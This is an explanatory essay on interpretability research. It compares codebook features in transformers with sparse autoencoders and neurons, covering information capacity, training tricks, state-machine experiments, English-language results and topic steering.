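The third criticism is of the sparse autoencoders of 2023, whose training penalised the sum of all the strengths. This pushes most strengths towards zero but doesn't force them to be exactly zero. Even a strength of 0.02 can matter next to a strength of 1. A thousand perpendicular features at 0.02 add up to a vector of length 0.02 × √1000, or about 0.63, and a later weight of 50 scales any one of those strengths up to 1. Tamkin and colleagues therefore worry that a network could pass on important information through activations that researchers ignore, which they call "smuggling".

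Newer autoencoders set most strengths to exactly zero. Suppose an autoencoder's initial strengths for five features are 3.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.05 and −0.7. A TopK autoencoder with *k* = 2 keeps 3.1 and 0.9 and replaces the others with zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder instead learns a threshold for each feature during training. It leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero, as *Gemma Scope* (2024) explains. If every threshold were 1, only 3.1 would remain. With JumpReLU, the number of active features can vary from one token to the next, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out, whereas TopK fixes it. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes JumpReLU and BatchTopK as the state of the art. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes only the average number of active features across a batch of inputs.

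These designs address the objection as Tamkin and colleagues stated it, but setting a feature to zero in the autoencoder doesn't change the network's own activations. Whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce is still in the activation vector, where later layers can use it. In a codebook network, however, a component with a codebook can pass on only its codes.

Even this guarantee covers only the components that have codebooks. The residual stream still carries continuous vectors past them. In the larger language model that Tamkin and colleagues analyse in detail, only the attention heads have codebooks, so the MLP blocks can pass on weak signals.

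Tigges and colleagues recently studied neurons in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that these weak activations carry little information.

Other models need more of their neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share ranged from 37.9% for the smallest model to 21.5% for the largest, which needed about 286,000 neurons per token. Average loss can also hide the importance of information that matters only occasionally. Weak activations seem less important than Tamkin and colleagues feared, but researchers can't safely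 ignore everything outside the top few percent.

A more serious problem is that TopK and JumpReLU let the strengths of the active features vary. A network could use those strengths to carry information that the features' labels don't cover.

### How much a choice of codes can carry

Tamkin and colleagues say that a single point can hold only one bit, which indicates whether a feature is present. They also calculate that a layer choosing one code from 10,000 can transmit 14 bits.

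The second figure comes from counting the layer's possible outputs. If the codebook has *C* codes and the layer selects *k* of them, the number of possible selections is "*C* choose *k*", and the capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of that number, rounded up. One code from 10,000 gives log₂ 10,000 = 13.29, which rounds up to 14. Eight codes chosen in order would give about 8 × 13.29 = 106.3 bits, but the layer adds the codes together, so their order doesn't matter. Eight codes can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so subtracting log₂ 40,320 = 15.3 bits leaves 91.

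| What the layer passes on | Capacity in bits | Share of the 4-bit vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 code from 10,000 | 14 | 0.3% |
| 8 codes from 10,000 | 91 | 2% |
| 100 codes from 10,000 | 804 | 20% |
| 1,024 numbers of 4 bits each | 4,096 | 100% |

The state of a single code can carry at most one bit on average, while the whole choice can carry 14 bits. A single code usually carries far less than one bit, because we could have guessed that it would be inactive. If the layer selects eight codes from 10,000 and uses them all equally often, each code is active 0.08% of the time, and its state carries only about 0.009 bits on average. Across 10,000 codes, this adds up to about 94 bits. The true total is slightly lower, at 91 bits, because exactly eight codes must be active, so their states aren't independent.

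The bottleneck is looser in the attention layers than the comparison with a 4,096-bit vector suggests. Each attention head has its own codebook, and the larger model has 16 heads per layer. With eight codes per head, one head can transmit 91 bits, about 2% of the vector's capacity, and a whole layer can transmit 16 × 91 = 1,456 bits, about a third. All these figures are upper limits, and a network that uses some codes much more often than others transmits less.

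If each of the eight selected features also had a strength stored in 16 bits, the strengths would add 128 bits, more than the choice of features provides. An autoencoder with exact zeros could therefore still have most of its capacity in the strengths, the part researchers find hardest to interpret.

### Forcing features to be on or off

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) tested whether removing activation strengths makes features clearer. It describes a feature from a TopK tool that responded to documentation in Python code when strongly active, but to a wide range of other text when weakly active. This roughly matches the softmax example, where meaning changes with distance along the line.

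Most of the tests used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of an MLP block from its input. In the binary version, every active feature had a strength of 1. A language model wrote descriptions of 400 features from examples, then tried to predict from each description where the feature would be active.

On average, the binary features of the small model SmolLM2-135M were at least as predictable as the ordinary ones. But some were active extremely often, in one case on more than half of all tokens, and these were hard to interpret. No ordinary feature was active on more than 10% of tokens. When the researchers weighted features by how often they were active, the binary version often did worse. It also damaged the model's predictions more when it replaced the original block.

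Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once held in weak activations moved into the very common features. They conclude that polysemanticity may be impossible to eliminate, although they can't prove this. They don't recommend binary features for most purposes.

Some results are more favourable to binary features. In a single run on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, binary features scored higher even after weighting, at 0.80 against 0.66 on one of the two tests, where 1 is perfect. In a separate test on the small model, fine-tuned binary transcoders identified labelled concepts better than fine-tuned ordinary ones in three of four layers. However, the scores can be too high. One binary feature for "search" scored perfectly even though it missed several uses of the word, because the test compared its active examples with random text rather than similar text.

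*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results for another binary design. This design lost no more information than the methods it was compared with, and its features were less often active on large parts of the data. Its training includes a term meant to prevent such constantly active features, so the problem Quirke and colleagues found may come from their training method rather than from binary features themselves.

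Both studies also describe existing networks, which learned to compute with continuous numbers. If binary features fit such a network badly, that is some evidence that it doesn't represent concepts as points, but weaker evidence about a network retrained to use codes. Quirke and colleagues suggest mixing binary and continuous features, since some concepts suit a binary format and others a continuous one.

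### Whether each code has one meaning

A code can have more than one meaning despite the one-bit limit, because a code that is active for both football and cooking still holds only one bit. Tamkin and colleagues concede that a network might spread one feature over several codes or assign several features to one code.

In their example of the first problem, codes 1 and 2 together represent happiness, and codes 1 and 3 together represent cars, so code 1 has no clear meaning on its own. They think the simple selection rule makes complicated combinations difficult, and point out that directions could combine in the same way.

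The point about directions is fair, but a network can still represent a concept with a pair of codes under the selection rule. Suppose the codes are perpendicular and have a length of 1, and the component computes the sum of codes 1 and 2 for a happy text. This sum has a cosine of 0.71 with each of those codes and 0 with every other code, so a layer with *k* = 2 selects exactly those two. A later neuron can detect happiness by adding its readings of codes 1 and 2 and responding only when the total exceeds 1.5. Using pairs could also let the network represent many more concepts, because 10,000 codes form almost 50 million pairs.

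Combinations of codes become confusing when the features they represent occur together. If codes 2 and 3 together represented sarcasm, a happy text about cars, which would activate codes 1, 2 and 3, would also look sarcastic. Like superposition, this arrangement works best for features that rarely occur together. Tamkin and colleagues suggest looking for codes that are regularly active together, which might show whether their networks represent features this way.

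The second problem occurred in Tamkin and colleagues' experiments on sequences of numbers, where several states of the process that generated the sequence sometimes shared a code. These states mostly had similar continuations. The researchers suggest using a larger codebook or letting *k* vary with the input, but they aren't sure that either would solve the problem. Some sharing is inevitable, because with *k* = 1 a layer has only 10,000 codes for an unlimited variety of texts.

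The best argument for points may be that sharing is less harmful with codes than with directions. If two texts activate the same codes in a component, its output is identical for both, so later layers can't use that output to tell the texts apart. With directions, two texts at 0.9 and 1.1 might look the same to an observer even though the network treats them differently, as in the softmax example. With codes, the observer still has to work out what the texts that share a code have in common, and later layers may be able to distinguish those texts using other information in the residual stream.

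## How a transformer is made to compute with codes

The case for points assumes that a network can still do its job when its components may only pass on codes. In *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) gave an early sign that this is possible. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it, with a codebook in the middle. It turned each picture of 128 × 128 pixels into a grid of 32 × 32 codes, each chosen from a set of 512, and the reconstructions were only slightly blurrier than the originals. On a standard measure of how well a model predicts small images, where lower is better, the discrete network scored 4.67 and a comparable continuous one scored 4.51.

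That network had a single discrete bottleneck. A transformer with codebooks can have several in every layer, so errors could build up from one layer to the next.

### From an activation vector to a sum of codes

Tamkin and colleagues start with an ordinary trained transformer and insert codebooks in its attention layers, its MLP blocks, or both. Each attention head gets its own codebook, which acts on the head's output just before it is added to the residual stream. An MLP block's codebook acts at the same point, on the block's final output.

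At each token, a codebook layer does the following:

1. It rescales the incoming activation vector to a standard size, which improved accuracy and stability.
2. It calculates the cosine between this vector and every code, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths.
3. It selects the *k* codes with the highest cosines.
4. It adds the selected codes together, passes on the sum and discards the original vector.

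Suppose a head outputs *a* = (2, 1.5), which has length 2.5, and *k* is 2. We can skip the rescaling and give the head a codebook of four codes, each of length 1.

| Code | Dot product with *a* | Cosine | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c*₁ = (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.80 | yes |
| *c*₂ = (0.6, 0.8) | 2.4 | 0.96 | yes |
| *c*₃ = (0, 1) | 1.5 | 0.60 | no |
| *c*₄ = (0.8, −0.6) | 0.7 | 0.28 | no |

The layer passes on *c*₁ + *c*₂ = (1.6, 0.8). It would pass on the same sum for (4, 3) or (0.2, 0.15), because the cosine doesn't depend on length. An ordinary head can contribute almost nothing at a token by outputting a vector close to zero. A head with a codebook always adds *k* codes, so its contribution can be that small only if training makes some of its codes very short.

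When every head and every MLP block has a codebook, they add only fixed code vectors to the residual stream, so no weak continuous signal can bypass the codebooks. In a model with four layers, four heads per layer and *k* = 1, the final stream at each token is the token's starting vector plus 20 code vectors, one from each head and MLP block. A list of 20 code numbers therefore describes everything the layers added at that token.

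### Training through a choice

The gradient of a number inside a network measures how much the loss would change if that number rose slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Selecting codes breaks this procedure because it gives the earlier layers no useful gradient. If the head's output changes from (2, 1.5) to (2, 1.6), the layer still selects *c*₁ and *c*₂ and still passes on (1.6, 0.8), so the gradient is zero. Once the second number rises above 2, *c*₃ replaces *c*₁ and the layer's output jumps to (0.6, 1.8).

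The usual way around this is the straight-through estimator, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, trace to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton treated a hard on-or-off threshold as if it let its input through unchanged, but only when calculating gradients. With codes, the layer outputs the sum of codes, and training copies the gradient with respect to that sum to the original vector.

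Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, give the trick as a formula. If *q* is what the codebook selects, the layer's output is

*a* + sg(*q* − *a*)

where sg, short for "stop-gradient", leaves a value as it is but makes training treat it as a constant. The two *a*'s cancel, so the output equals *q*. But because everything inside sg counts as a constant, the output responds to changes in *a* as though it were *a*.

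The copied gradient is useful but inexact. Bengio and colleagues call the estimator "clearly" biased, and note that it gives the right sign for a single layer of neurons but not necessarily through several. The codebook networks still train with up to 24 layers. The residual stream probably helps a great deal, since gradients can flow along it without passing through any codebook. The error in the copied gradient also shrinks as activations get closer to their codes, according to a derivation in *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026).

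Tamkin and colleagues train the whole network on the sum of two losses. One is the ordinary language-model loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct next token. The other is a reconstruction loss, the mean squared difference between the codebook's input and output. Without the reconstruction loss, the codes often grew longer and longer and made training unstable, because the cosine rule does not limit their length.

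A stop-gradient on the codebook's input lets the reconstruction loss move the codes towards the activations without moving the activations towards the codes. Tamkin and colleagues found that this was important for preserving the network's capabilities. Van den Oord and colleagues, by contrast, added a term that does move activations towards codes. In their autoencoder, the codes are updated only to reduce their distance to the activations. In the codebook transformers, the selected codes also receive the gradient of the language-model loss, so a code can move to where it helps prediction even if that takes it further from the activation.

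In the example, the sum of codes differs from the head's output by (1.6 − 2, 0.8 − 1.5) = (−0.4, −0.7), so the reconstruction loss is (0.16 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.325. Its gradient for each selected code is (−0.4, −0.7). Suppose the language-model loss has the gradient (0.6, 0.2) at the layer's output. The total gradient for *c*₁ and *c*₂ is then (0.2, −0.5). Training moves against the gradient, so with a step size of 0.1, *c*₁ moves to (0.98, 0.05) and *c*₂ to (0.58, 0.85). The earlier layers receive only the language-model gradient, (0.6, 0.2), and learn to make both of the head's numbers slightly smaller. Codes *c*₃ and *c*₄ do not change.

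### A language with a hundred states

Nobody has a full list of the features in real text, so it is hard to check whether codes have found them. Tamkin and colleagues therefore built an artificial dataset, TokFSM, from a finite state machine, a process that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. Their machine has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state has ten randomly chosen successors, and the machine is equally likely to move to any of them.

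The network receives each state as two separate digits. The sequence 18, 00, 39 becomes 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9, and a full sequence has 128 digits. To predict well, the network has to combine pairs of digits into states and learn each state's successors. Suppose 59 is the only successor of 40 that begins with a 5. After 4, 0, 5, the next digit must then be 9, but the network can only determine this if it retains the 40, because a 5 after some other state might begin 52.

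The task therefore calls for two kinds of feature. There are 100 states, which matter when the network predicts the first digit of the next state. There are also 686 combinations of a state and the first digit of its successor, which matter when it predicts the second digit. (The number is below 1,000 because some of a state's ten successors begin with the same digit.)

Even someone who knew the machine perfectly couldn't tell which of the ten successors comes next, so the lowest possible loss after the first state is half the natural logarithm of 10 per digit, or about 1.15. The transformer, with four layers, four heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers, reached 1.179 before the researchers added codebooks, so it had learned the machine almost completely.

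This test is very favourable to points because a state machine is either in a given state or not, so none of the features that matter comes in degrees. Failure would have been strong evidence against the idea of computing with codes, but success is little evidence about features such as sadness, which can vary in degree.

### The cost in accuracy

Tamkin and colleagues measured what fraction of the transitions in each model's generated sequences the machine allows. Choosing states at random would give 10%.

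| Codebooks on | *k* | Codes per codebook | Loss | Next-digit accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | – | 1.179 | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| attention heads | 1 | 2,000 | 1.180 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| heads and MLP blocks | 1 | 10,000 | 1.269 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| heads and MLP blocks | 4 | 2,000 | 1.204 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| heads and MLP blocks | 16 | 20,000 | 1.183 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
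| heads and MLP blocks | 128 | 20,000 | 1.178 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

Codebooks on the attention heads alone barely reduce the model's performance, even with one code per head. This makes sense because a head in this task mainly has to fetch an earlier digit, which has only ten possible values, and the MLP blocks can still process what it fetches with continuous numbers.

With one code per component everywhere, more than a third of the transitions are invalid. Next-digit accuracy barely reflects this, because even a perfect model usually can't predict which successor comes next. The loss is also lower than the share of invalid transitions would suggest. A model that gave valid transitions only 63.65% of the probability on real sequences would have a loss of at least 1.38, well above the 1.269 that Tamkin and colleagues report. Many of the errors therefore probably arise when the model continues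 its own output rather than real sequences.

The bottleneck is wide enough in principle, since the codebook has 10,000 codes and the network needs to distinguish only about 800 contexts (states, combinations and the first digit of a sequence). The last MLP block could have one code per context, with each code encoding the right prediction. Training didn't find this arrangement, so the result may reflect the difficulty of learning codes more than the limits of what they can express.

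Raising *k* recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy, although codebook size also differs between the models. But at *k* = 128, an MLP block adds up as many codes as its output has numbers. By the earlier capacity calculation, a choice of 128 codes from 20,000 can carry about 1,100 bits, more than twice the capacity of a vector of 128 four-bit numbers. The codebooks therefore hardly constrain the network that matches the original with codebooks everywhere.

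### What the codes stand for

Tamkin and colleagues analyzed in detail the model with *k* = 1 everywhere, which lost the most accuracy but is the easiest to interpret. Each component outputs one code per token, so a researcher can collect the tokens at which a code is active and look for what they have in common. This would be much harder with 128 codes in every sum. The clearest interpretations therefore come from a model that often breaks the machine's rules, and the experiment doesn't produce a network that is both accurate everywhere and easy to interpret.

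The codes suggest how this model processes a state such as 53. The first MLP block has only 11 active codes, about one for each digit. Attention heads and MLP blocks work in parallel in this design, so the first block receives only the current digit. Some attention heads have codes for states that start with a particular digit, such as 51, 52 and 53. Tamkin and colleagues are unsure what these codes are for, since the states have nothing else in common, but suggest that a later layer may use them to identify the state. That seems likely, because at the digit 3 the network has to retrieve the 5 before it can recognise 53.

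State codes, each active on the second digit of one particular state, appear from the second MLP block onwards. For example, one code in the third block is active on the 0 in 40, but not on other zeros. The same blocks contain state-plus-digit codes, which are active on a specific digit after a specific state. According to the Stanford AI Lab, almost every state has its own code. The researchers could not recognise a pattern in other codes.

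To compare codes with neurons, Tamkin and colleagues used each state code as a detector for its state. A detector's precision is the share of its activations that are correct, and its recall is the share of the state's occurrences that it detects. For each code, they set a threshold on every neuron so that the neuron's recall matched the code's, then picked the neuron with the highest precision. The codes averaged 97.1% precision, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons.

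Tamkin and colleagues take this as evidence that codebooks can minimise superposition. The comparison is weaker evidence for states than for state-plus-digit combinations. By their count, each layer has 128 neurons, so a layer could have represented each of the 100 states with its own neuron, without superposition. Only the 686 state-plus-digit features outnumber the neurons.

The choice of neurons may also have made the comparison too easy. The figure of 128 matches the number of values an MLP block outputs, while the block's hidden layer normally has several times as many units. If the researchers tested the output values, they had little reason to expect clear meanings, because the axes of that space have no special role.

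More importantly, neurons are not the strongest version of the direction view. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, look for features among learned directions instead. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* scores features by how well automatically written descriptions match their activations. Learned directions also scored significantly better than neurons, even without the learned thresholds that might have given them an unfair advantage.

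Codes and learned directions therefore both beat neurons. To choose between them, researchers could train a sparse autoencoder on the original TokFSM transformer and measure its precision on the same states. The first studies using sparse autoencoders on language models appeared at about the same time as the codebook work, which may explain why Tamkin and colleagues didn't include this comparison.

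### States that share a code

Tamkin and colleagues call a code pure if it is active for only one state or one combination of state and digit. Purity was very high in the earliest layer where they looked for such codes. It declined in later layers, where states with similar continuations increasingly shared a code. The researchers suggest that the network first identifies the state and then gradually shifts to predicting what follows.

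The structure of the task makes this plausible. With random successors, about 60% of the combinations of state and digit should leave only one possible second digit. For example, if a 5 after 40 can only begin 59, and a 1 after 88 can only begin 19, the next digit is certain to be 9 in both cases. A layer that only has to produce the next digit does not need to distinguish these contexts, and there are only ten such certain predictions, one for each digit.

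Some features had to share codes in the last MLP block, which had 247 active codes for 786 features. If two states with similar but not identical successors share a code, the model may move from one state to a successor of the other. This could explain some of the invalid transitions. However, the two MLP blocks before the last used about 1,000 codes each, and their output also reaches the final prediction.

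Merging makes it harder to assign each code a single meaning. We can describe an early code by the input that activates it, such as "the state is 40". A late code may have a clear role, such as "the next digit is 9", even if the states that activate it seem unrelated. Low purity in a late layer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its codes lack clear roles. Merging could also happen in a continuous network, which could give similar activation vectors to contexts with the same continuation.

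### Swapping one state for another

To test whether the network uses these codes, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active code with the code for a different state and let the network continue. If each code represents the state it is labeled with, the network should predict the successors of the new state.

Tamkin and colleagues measured success with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If the original state leads to a first digit of 1 or 2, the target state leads to 2 or 3, and both digits are equally likely in each case, the divergence between these predictions is 0.5 bits. A swap that changes the network's prediction to 10% for 1, 50% for 2 and 40% for 3 reduces the divergence from the target to 0.054 bits. The researchers scaled their results so that the starting divergence was always 1, which would make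 this result 0.11.

Replacing the state codes in the MLP blocks moved the predictions most of the way to those of the target state. Replacing the state-plus-digit codes made the predictions almost identical to the target's. Replacing the codes in only one MLP block, or in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect. These results are averages over 500 random transitions.

The codes thus affect what the network computes and don't just correlate with the states. Although each code is easy to find and replace, the weak effect of single swaps shows that the network stores the same information, such as "the machine is in state 40", in several places. When a researcher changes one block, the others still contribute codes for the old state.

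The experiment is less informative about whether points are better than directions. Replacing the code (1, 0) with (0, 1) has the same effect as adding the vector (−1, 1), so a swap is also a form of steering. A swap is more practical because the researcher doesn't have to find the right strength. When *k* = 1, the code is the component's entire output, so the swap replaces all of it.

That completeness makes success less surprising. Tamkin and colleagues compare their experiment to an interchange intervention, in which researchers copy a block's whole activation vector from one input to another in an ordinary network and see whether the output changes accordingly. If the MLP blocks hold the information about the state, replacing everything they output should change the prediction in a network with or without codes. Codes make the intervention easier because the same code stands for state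 40 wherever it occurs, so researchers don't have to find a suitable second input to copy from.

### Unused codes

Most of the codes in the analysed model are never active. Tamkin and colleagues counted the codes that occurred in 10,240 test sequences, or about 1.3 million digits. The model has 20 codebooks with 10,000 codes each, and their counts add up to 13,855 active codes, about 7% of the total. The number of active codes per codebook ranges from 11 in the first MLP block to 3,071 in one head of the third layer.

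Codes can go out of use because a code only receives a gradient when the layer selects it. Lu and colleagues point out that the activations keep moving while a code goes unselected, because the layers before the codebook are also learning. In the earlier example, *c*₄ had a cosine of just 0.28 and didn't move. If the head's outputs drift further away from it, the layer will never select it, and it will never get the update that could bring it back.

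Lu and colleagues propose two remedies for unused codes in networks that reconstruct images. One pulls unselected codes, as well as the selected one, towards each activation, with nearby codes pulled most strongly. The other passes the codebook through a small trainable network, so every update moves all the codes together. On a dataset of 30,000 faces, both methods brought nearly all codes into use and improved the reconstructions. *Scalable Training for Vector-Quantized Networks with 100% Codebook Utilization* (2025) describes the same vicious circle and presents a method that, according to its title, uses every code.

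Codes go unused in TokFSM partly because the codebooks are too big for a task with about 800 contexts. But accuracy was worse when Tamkin and colleagues started with fewer codes. Perhaps having more codes makes it more likely that one lies close to each group of activations at the start of training, and the rest are not needed after that.

Using more codes can also make a network harder to interpret. The next state depends only on the current one, so a head with 3,071 active codes must be separating contexts by information irrelevant to the prediction, such as older digits. If training forced the network to use all 10,000 codes in each codebook, a single state would be spread over many codes, and researchers would have to find all of them to explain how the network represents that state.

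## What codebook language models show

Ordinary text is a harder test for codes than TokFSM because many of its properties come in degrees. Tamkin and colleagues therefore also added codebooks to two models of English. The smaller model has one layer and 21 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model. The larger model, from the Pythia family of open models, has 24 layers and 410 million parameters. The researchers trained it further on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

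### Accuracy and speed on real text

The original TinyStories model predicted 56.22% of next tokens correctly, and further training on the stories raised this to 59.27%. The second figure is the fairer baseline because the codebook models also had the extra training. With codebooks on the attention heads and *k* = 8, accuracy was 57.91%, about 1.4 percentage points below that baseline. With a codebook on the MLP block and *k* = 100, it was 59.47%, which is 0.2 points above the baseline.

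Performance dropped more on WikiText. The last column of the table extends the earlier capacity calculation to a whole layer, assuming 10,000 codes per codebook.

| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy | Bits per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.52% | 16,384 |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.75% | – |
| 410M, attention heads, *k* = 8 | 2.74 | 46.68% | 1,456 |
| 410M, attention heads, *k* = 64 | 2.55 | 48.44% | about 8,900 |
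| 410M, MLP blocks, *k* = 100 | 3.03 | 42.47% | 804 |
| 410M, MLP blocks in 16 segments, *k* = 64 each | 2.57 | 48.46% | about 8,900 |

With eight codes per head, the large model is about as accurate as a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and no codebooks. Its loss of 2.74 means it typically gives the correct token a probability of 6.5%, compared with 9.0% for the large model without codebooks.

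In a summary of the work, Tamkin and colleagues write that accuracy usually falls by less than 5%, even though the codebooks shrink the information in an activation vector more than 100-fold. The 5% figure is correct for the attention codebooks if it means percentage points. The 100-fold figure comes from comparing a single codebook's 91 bits with a full vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers. For a whole attention layer, the reduction is only about 11-fold.

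Codebooks on the MLP blocks lowered performance by 8 points. The researchers recovered most of this with product quantization, which split each block's output into 16 segments of 64 numbers. With *k* = 64, each 64-number segment is a sum of 64 codes, so the bottleneck is no longer very tight. The researchers also trained these codes with a learning rate ten times higher, which added 4–5 points by itself. They didn't use the higher rate for the undivided MLP codebooks, which may partly explain the poor result.

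None of these WikiText models has codebooks on both its attention heads and its MLP blocks, a combination that hurt performance on TokFSM when *k* was small. It is still an open question how well a 24-layer language model would predict text if every component had to use codes.

Codebooks also make the model slower. For every token, it compares activation vectors with 10,000 codes in each of 384 codebooks, one for each attention head. This cut the speed of the 410M model from 14.8 to 4.6 tokens per second. Using FAISS, a software library that searches for similar vectors efficiently, raised it to 7.2.

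### Fitting codes to a frozen network

Training changed these networks' weights along with the codes, so their accuracy doesn't show whether ordinary networks already use something similar. Tamkin and colleagues also ran ablations, which repeat an experiment without some part of the method, and these give more direct evidence. All the codebooks were on attention heads.

| What training adjusted | TinyStories | WikiText |
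|---|---|---|
| Codes and network, starting from the trained model | 57.91% | 46.16% |
| Codes and network, starting from random weights | 55.67% | 38.53% |
| Only the codes, to predict text | 47.08% | 31.22% |
| Only the codes, to reconstruct activations | 51.73% | 28.35% |

In the last row, which matters most for the dispute, using codes trained to reproduce each head's output in an ordinary network lowered accuracy on WikiText from 50.52% to 28.35%. If each head already produced a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list, the codes should have found those vectors, and the network should have worked almost as well as before. The drop is evidence that the heads don't already use this format.

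The drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because errors can build up over 24 layers. If each layer reduced the remaining accuracy by 2.4%, the total loss would match the one observed. In the one-layer TinyStories model, the same procedure reduced accuracy only from 56.22% to 51.73%.

The codes may also have been far from optimal. On TinyStories, codes trained to predict text predicted it less well than codes trained only to reconstruct activations. Better training should at least have closed that gap, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't tune each ablation thoroughly.

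This format might also fail in a network that does represent features as points, because an attention head outputs a weighted average of what it fetches from earlier tokens. Suppose it fetches the fixed vectors (4, 0) from one token and (0, 4) from another. It outputs (3, 1) if it weights them 75% and 25%, and (2, 2) if it weights them equally. The output can therefore vary continuously even when everything the head fetches is a point. MLP blocks don't average over tokens, but the ablations didn't cover them.

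The selection rule is another possible cause. Quirke and colleagues point out that a codebook uses the same vectors to select features and to write them, and that it has no bias terms, which could act as thresholds. The earlier example had cat at (1, 0), happy at (0.6, 0.8) and question at (0, 1). Suppose each feature is either present or absent, and each text has exactly two of them. A question about a cat then has the vector (1, 1). The most similar code is happy, with a cosine of 0.99, so the codebook selects a feature that is absent. A neuron that adds the two coordinates and responds above 2.2 would avoid this mistake, because the sum is 2.4 when happy is present and 2 when it is absent.

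The ablation also lacks a comparison with directions. Researchers could replace every head's output with a weighted sum of eight learned directions and measure the accuracy. If it stayed close to 50%, feature strengths would clearly matter. If it also fell below 30%, the more likely cause would be the limit of eight features or accumulated errors.

The results for models that started from random weights are harder to interpret. On TinyStories, these models did only about two points worse than those that started from a trained model, so a small network can learn to use codes from the beginning. The larger gap on WikiText may have little to do with codes, because the trained Pythia model had already learned from a much larger and more varied set of text.

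### What the codes respond to

Tamkin and colleagues interpreted codes by looking at the tokens on which they were active. In the WikiText model, one code was active on months after a preposition, such as "August" in "at Toulon in August". Others were active on years in the 2000s, units of area, or names beginning with B, including "Bahamas" and "Bockscar". The TinyStories model had codes for fighting, fire, negative emotions, and characters finding things.

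Some codes were active near the relevant word instead of on it. The fighting code was active on "the" in "fighting over the thread" and on "over" in "got into a fight over". Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information at nearby tokens and uses attention to retrieve it. The code could also have a narrower role than its label suggests. The word after "fighting over the" will probably name what the characters are fighting about, and the code might help to predict that word.

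These examples are not representative. Tamkin and colleagues found sensible interpretations for most codes in the single-layer models, but many codes in the 24-layer model looked uninterpretable to them at a glance. They hope that more human effort or better training would help. They also suggest larger codebooks, since a larger model probably represents more features than its current codes can separate.

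The codes also differ greatly in how often they are active. In a TinyStories model with *k* = 1, a few were active extremely often and many hardly ever, much like words in a language. If very common codes are as hard to interpret as the very common binary features that Quirke and colleagues found, a person could understand most of the codes and still not understand most of what the network does on a typical token.

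### Codes against neurons, again

Tamkin and colleagues also compared codes with neurons on WikiText, using regular expressions (search patterns for text). They collected codes that seemed to have a simple meaning, such as years beginning with 2, and wrote a regular expression for each, in this case a 2 followed by three more digits. They treated each expression's matches as the correct answers and picked the best neuron for it as they had on TokFSM. The codes' average precision was more than 30% higher than the best neurons'.

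The patterns were imperfect. For example, the one for countries left out some countries and spellings, so a code or neuron that correctly responded to a missing country lost precision. This probably made both codes and neurons look worse than they were.

The choice of features is a bigger problem, as the researchers recognise. They started with codes that were easy to interpret, then looked for neurons that responded to the same thing. The WikiText model has 3.84 million codes, so some could match a simple pattern well even if most were unclear. Starting with the clearest neurons and looking for matching codes might give the opposite result. A fairer test would choose the features before looking at the codes or neurons.

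Tamkin and colleagues argue that their exhaustive search for the best neuron reduces this bias, but the 410 million they give as the number of neurons is the number of parameters. With MLP blocks of the usual width, a network of this size has about 98,000 neurons, far fewer than it has codes. The test shows that some codes track simple patterns better than any neuron does, but it doesn't show that a typical code is clearer than a typical neuron.

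### Steering the topic

The researchers then tested whether codes affect the model's output. They looked for codes active on more than half of a text's tokens, and kept those that often seemed to be active on texts about the same topic. They found 18 such codes for football, across eight attention heads. While the model generated text, they activated the topic's codes at every token, including those in the prompt.

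They did this in two ways. In the milder version, each topic code replaced one of the eight codes a head had selected, starting with the least similar. In the stronger version, they replaced all eight with copies of a single topic code chosen for that head. The table gives the share of WikiText continuations that mentioned the topic.

| Topic | No steering | Each topic code once | Eight copies per head |
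|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% (18 codes) | 75.0% (4 heads) |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% (18 codes) | 95.0% (8 heads) |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% (12 codes) | 90.0% (5 heads) |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% (17 codes) | 85.0% (11 heads) |

In TinyStories, the milder version was enough for most topics. It raised mentions of dragons from 2.5% to 65%, of flowers from 0% to 90% and of fire from 2.5% to 100%. Although a topic's codes were active from the start, the topic often appeared only many words later, where it fitted the story. In the published version of the paper, Tamkin and colleagues also steered the gender of pronouns.

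All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests that each comes from 40 texts. The stronger effects are far too large to be due to chance. The milder effects on films and songs are less certain, because they would amount to only six and five more texts.

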